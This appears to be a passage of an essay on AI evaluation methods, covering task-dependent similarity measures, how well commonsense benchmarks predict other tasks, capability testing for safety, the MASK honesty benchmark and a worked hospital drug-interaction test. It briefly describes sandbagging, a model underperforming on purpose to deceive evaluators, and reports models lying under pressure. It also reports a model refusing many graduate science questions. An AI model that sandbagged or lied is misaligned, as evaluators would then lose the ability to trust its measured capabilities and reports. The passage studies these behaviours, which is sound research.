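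Computing is often a small part of an evaluation's cost. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) spent $65 to score 23 open models on 19 sets of questions by comparing answer probabilities.

### Whether any measurement is free of a task

One can object that none of these methods is task-agnostic. According to the entry on AI model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can measure a cognitive ability only indirectly, through performance on a task. Even when nobody asks the model a question, someone has to choose the sentences, the labels for a probe, or the candidate answers for a ranking.

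Measures of distance also have tasks built into them. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proved this for several measures that compare the internal states of two networks, including linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a researcher gives both networks the same inputs and labels each input 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. For each network, she fits a linear readout, with a penalty on large weights, to predict the labels from that network's internal states. She then multiplies the two predictions for each input and adds up the products. The average of this sum over all possible coin tosses, suitably scaled, is the CKA score.

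For example, one network records only whether the subject of each of four sentences is plural, as 1, 1, −1 and −1. A second network records the same values and also each sentence's length, as 3, −3, 3 and −3. Readouts for "plural" give identical results in the two networks, but their CKA score is only 0.11, because random labels depend on length as often as on whether the subject is plural, and the second network records length on a larger scale. A researcher who uses CKA has therefore chosen the task of predicting every possible labelling of the inputs, including the many that match no concept.

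If every measurement includes a task, what we can infer about a system's abilities depends on how tasks relate to abilities, and they are only loosely related. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) spells out an argument that researchers usually leave implicit when they introduce a new task: a system needs certain abilities to do the task well, and competent speakers use these abilities too, so a system that masters the task brings us closer to modelling language in general.

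The argument fails if a model can do the task using a shortcut. The claim about which abilities the task requires must also be specific enough to be wrong, unlike "This task requires the ability to do this task", which is always true and therefore uninformative.

Schlangen adds two assumptions that are harder to check. Separability means that the abilities behind the task are independent of the rest of language, so a solution tailored to the task doesn't interfere elsewhere. Exhaustivity means that the task draws on the whole of an ability, so a system that has it for one task has it for all. Without exhaustivity, a good score shows only that the system has the ability in the form that task requires. The attention heads that seem to represent "antonym in multiple choice" may be an example of such a task-specific ability inside a model.

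The objection is correct, but some methods depend on their tasks less than others. Researchers can identify something that a task adds, remove it and measure again. Melanie Mitchell describes an example from infant psychology in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet that tried to climb a hill, a helper that pushed it up and a hinderer that pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, which suggested that they prefer helpful behaviour. Another group then noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only after it had been helped. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the hinderer, the babies preferred the hinderer. The first group disputed this experiment, but in 2024 a replication of the original study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the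 helper. All of these studies used tasks, but the later ones could still correct the earlier ones.

Researchers can also measure how many of a model's failures on a task come from missing prerequisites. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a multimodal model's ordinary performance on a task with its performance when it is given the prerequisites. Suppose a model can say which of two pictured objects is heavier in 50% of cases, and in 80% when the prompt names the objects. Then 30 percentage points of its errors come from failing to recognize the objects rather than from misjudging their weight. A third measurement, with wrong names in the prompt, shows how easily false prerequisites mislead the model. The researchers still have to decide what counts as a prerequisite, but anyone who disagrees can repeat the test with a different list.

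Adding a chance baseline to an evaluation takes only arithmetic. Yang and colleagues use an English test of physical common sense with 103 four-choice and 100 two-choice questions, and give each group equal weight. Guessing therefore scores (25 + 50) / 2 = 37.5% on average, so a score of 40% is almost no evidence that a model has physical common sense.

### If only performance matters

A more radical reply is that evaluators should stop worrying about competence. Someone who wants a translation cares whether it is good, not whether the system understands the concepts behind it. Schlangen accepts that a task needs no further justification if it has direct, measurable value to a user. On this view, the hidden knowledge that probes find matters little if it never appears in the model's output.

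For a fixed product with a fixed use, I find no good answer to this, and none seems necessary.

Judging a product by a benchmark instead of by its actual use works only if the benchmark predicts performance on other tasks. Mitchell argues that benchmark scores rarely predict this.

Gevers and Daelemans tested the claim for common sense. They ranked 23 models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four well-known benchmarks. They also ranked the models on eight tasks that require similar background knowledge in richer contexts, such as recognizing sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and tracking what a character falsely believes. If the benchmarks measure reusable common sense, the rankings should agree. The table gives averages over the eight tasks. The last row shows what a random order of 23 models would produce.

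| Benchmark | Rank correlation with the richer tasks | Average shift in rank | Overlap of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA | 0.38 | 5.7 places | 0.21 |
| WinoGrande | 0.34 | 5.7 places | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | 5.9 places | 0.10 |
| Social IQA | 0.28 | 6.3 places | 0.20 |
| Random order | 0 | 7.7 places | 0.08 |

The overlap is the number of models in both top-three lists divided by the number in at least one, so two lists that share one model score 0.2. HellaSwag was hardly better than random choice at picking the best three models.

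Correlations varied widely around the averages. WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with the false-belief task, and the benchmarks also predicted results on TRIP, a test of whether events are physically plausible. For implied meanings, several correlations were negative under one of the two scoring methods. Benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own domain than with tasks from other domains. Other researchers had revised the four benchmarks to remove known flaws, but the revised versions predicted no better than the originals. WinoGrande's correlation with the false-belief task fell to 0.35 in the revised version.

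General ability may explain much of the limited correlation between commonsense scores and task results. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, family and scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense, no correlation remained significant, but 23 models are too few for so many adjustments. Gevers and Daelemans also predicted each family's results from the other five families. For false beliefs, predictions from size and the unrelated benchmarks alone were worse than guessing the average (R² = −0.28), while adding the commonsense scores explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.48). The commonsense benchmarks therefore contain useful information, but only for some tasks.

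Small tests probably lowered the correlations. One of the eight tasks has only 31 items, so a model that is right half the time has a standard error of nine percentage points, which is enough to change how models rank. But the researchers scored every task by the probabilities of listed answers, which should have made the rankings agree more. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The lesson for a user who cares only about performance is to test the model on the work it will do. If that work keeps changing, the user again needs to know what carries over from one task to another, which is the question about competence.

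### Ruling out an ability and relying on one

In safety work, the two kinds of error can have very different consequences. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A system might therefore have a dangerous capability but fail a test for it, either because of the format or because it didn't try. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) lists deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as one way a model could deceive its evaluators.

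Suppose that before any test there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. These invented figures compare a demanding test with one that offers hints and an easy format:

| | Demanding test | Low-demand test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes if it has the ability | 50% | 95% |
| Passes if it lacks the ability | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that it has the ability after a pass | 86% | 54% |
| Chance that it has the ability after a failure | 11% | 1.5% |

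An evaluator who wants to rule out the ability should use the low-demand test, because a failure there is much more reassuring than a failure on a high-demand test. She might compare probabilities, or let the model practise first, as in train-before-test. She will get more false alarms, but she can investigate them.

For someone who wants to rely on a model, by contrast, a false success is the more serious error, and the test should include the demands of the real work. If nurses will paste in long, untidy notes, the test should contain notes like that.

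The same answers may need to be scored differently for different purposes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model refused many of them because of its safeguards. When an older Claude model answered the refused questions instead, the combined score was 93.18%. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The lower score is the relevant one for a chemist who needs answers from this model alone, but it would be badly misleading as evidence that the model lacks scientific knowledge.

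### Separating honesty from accuracy

A false statement can come from ignorance or from dishonesty, and a test that only checks facts can't tell them apart. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore establish what a model believes before they judge whether it lies. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

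1. Ask the model about the proposition three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief, B.
2. Give the model a prompt that creates pressure to state something false, and record its statement, S.
3. Compare S with B to measure honesty, and B with the truth, T, to measure accuracy.

A model that states a falsehood under pressure may be inaccurate but honest, because it believes the falsehood, or accurate but lying, because it knows the truth. The neutral questions work much like a matched control, because they show whether the model can supply the fact without that pressure.

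The paper lists lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. A benchmark that did not separate accuracy from honesty could have counted greater knowledge as greater honesty.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief raise it. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs in 50% of cases and lies in half of those, while a large model has consistent beliefs in 90% of cases and lies in 40% of those. The small model scores 0.75 and the large one 0.64, although the large one lies less often when it has a consistent belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so this could explain part of the negative correlation. A fairer comparison would include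 only cases with a consistent belief.

The best honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, are now about 96%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a researcher's preview of results for seven newer models, reports that most still fit the old trend but two are much more honest than their compute would predict.

Smith and colleagues doubt that every lie in MASK is a real attempt to deceive. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether such prompts were to be expected in real use, and most found the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from actual users. The model may therefore be writing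 fiction rather than lying. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case the belief recorded earlier no longer applies.

Ren and colleagues have some evidence for their labels. They asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But an actor would also admit that his lines were false, so this is better evidence that the model knew the statement was untrue than that it meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is meant to compare how readily models lie, not to label single answers.

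It is also unclear how far the scores carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as the impostor in a game of deception and found no significant relationship. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### A worked choice: drug interactions

Suppose a hospital wants a model to check discharge notes for dangerous combinations of medicines. The hospital's evaluator has paid access that only lets her send text and read answers. She can't use probes or interventions, and probably can't use sentence probabilities or fine-tuning either. She can still use matched controls, flipped pairs, several tasks and stated rules. Because the hospital will rely on the model, a false success is the error to avoid.

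She first tests the model on the real task. A pharmacist helps her write 100 notes, each listing ten medicines, two of which interact dangerously. In a copy of each note, she replaces one of those two with a medicine that is safe with the others. She asks the model to review each note, as the hospital would, without hinting that anything is wrong. She counts refusals separately, since they matter to the hospital but aren't evidence of ignorance.

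Suppose that, across 100 pairs of notes, the model raises an alarm for 84 of the dangerous notes and 30 of the safe copies. The 84% alone overstates how well the model tells them apart, because it doesn't include the false alarms. The model gets both notes right in only 60 pairs.

To find out why, she runs two more tests. As a matched control, she asks which two medicines in each note have the same dose. This requires careful reading but no pharmacology. The model gets 95% right, so reading is not the main problem. She then names the two medicines from each note and asks directly whether they interact. Now the model gets both versions right in 85 pairs. It evidently knows about many interactions that it misses in a full list.

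The hospital could use this by having a program query the model about every pair of medicines a patient takes. But a patient on ten medicines has 45 pairs, and if the model wrongly flags 10% of safe pairs, staff will see four or five false alarms for that patient. The hospital would need to test this setup separately.

None of this shows whether the model understands how interactions work or has memorised a list. To test that, she can ask it about invented medicines. If an enzyme breaks down medicine X and medicine Y blocks that enzyme, the level of X in the body should rise. If Y makes the enzyme more active, the level should fall. She asks for the reason as well as the answer, and the pharmacist grades both. A model that succeeds here but misses real interactions knows the rule but lacks facts. A model that recognises real interactions but fails here may be unsafe with medicines too new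 to appear in its training text. She should not accept the model's approval of its own answers as evidence, given the consistency dilemma found in medical conversations.

If a regulator feared that the model could help a poisoner, the 85 pairs from the direct questions would matter more than the 60 from the notes, and even 85 might be an underestimate. The 16 dangerous notes that the model missed are reason enough for the hospital not to rely on it yet. Even if the model had missed none of the 100, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Supporting a claim of fewer than one miss in a thousand would take about 3,000 dangerous notes with no misses.
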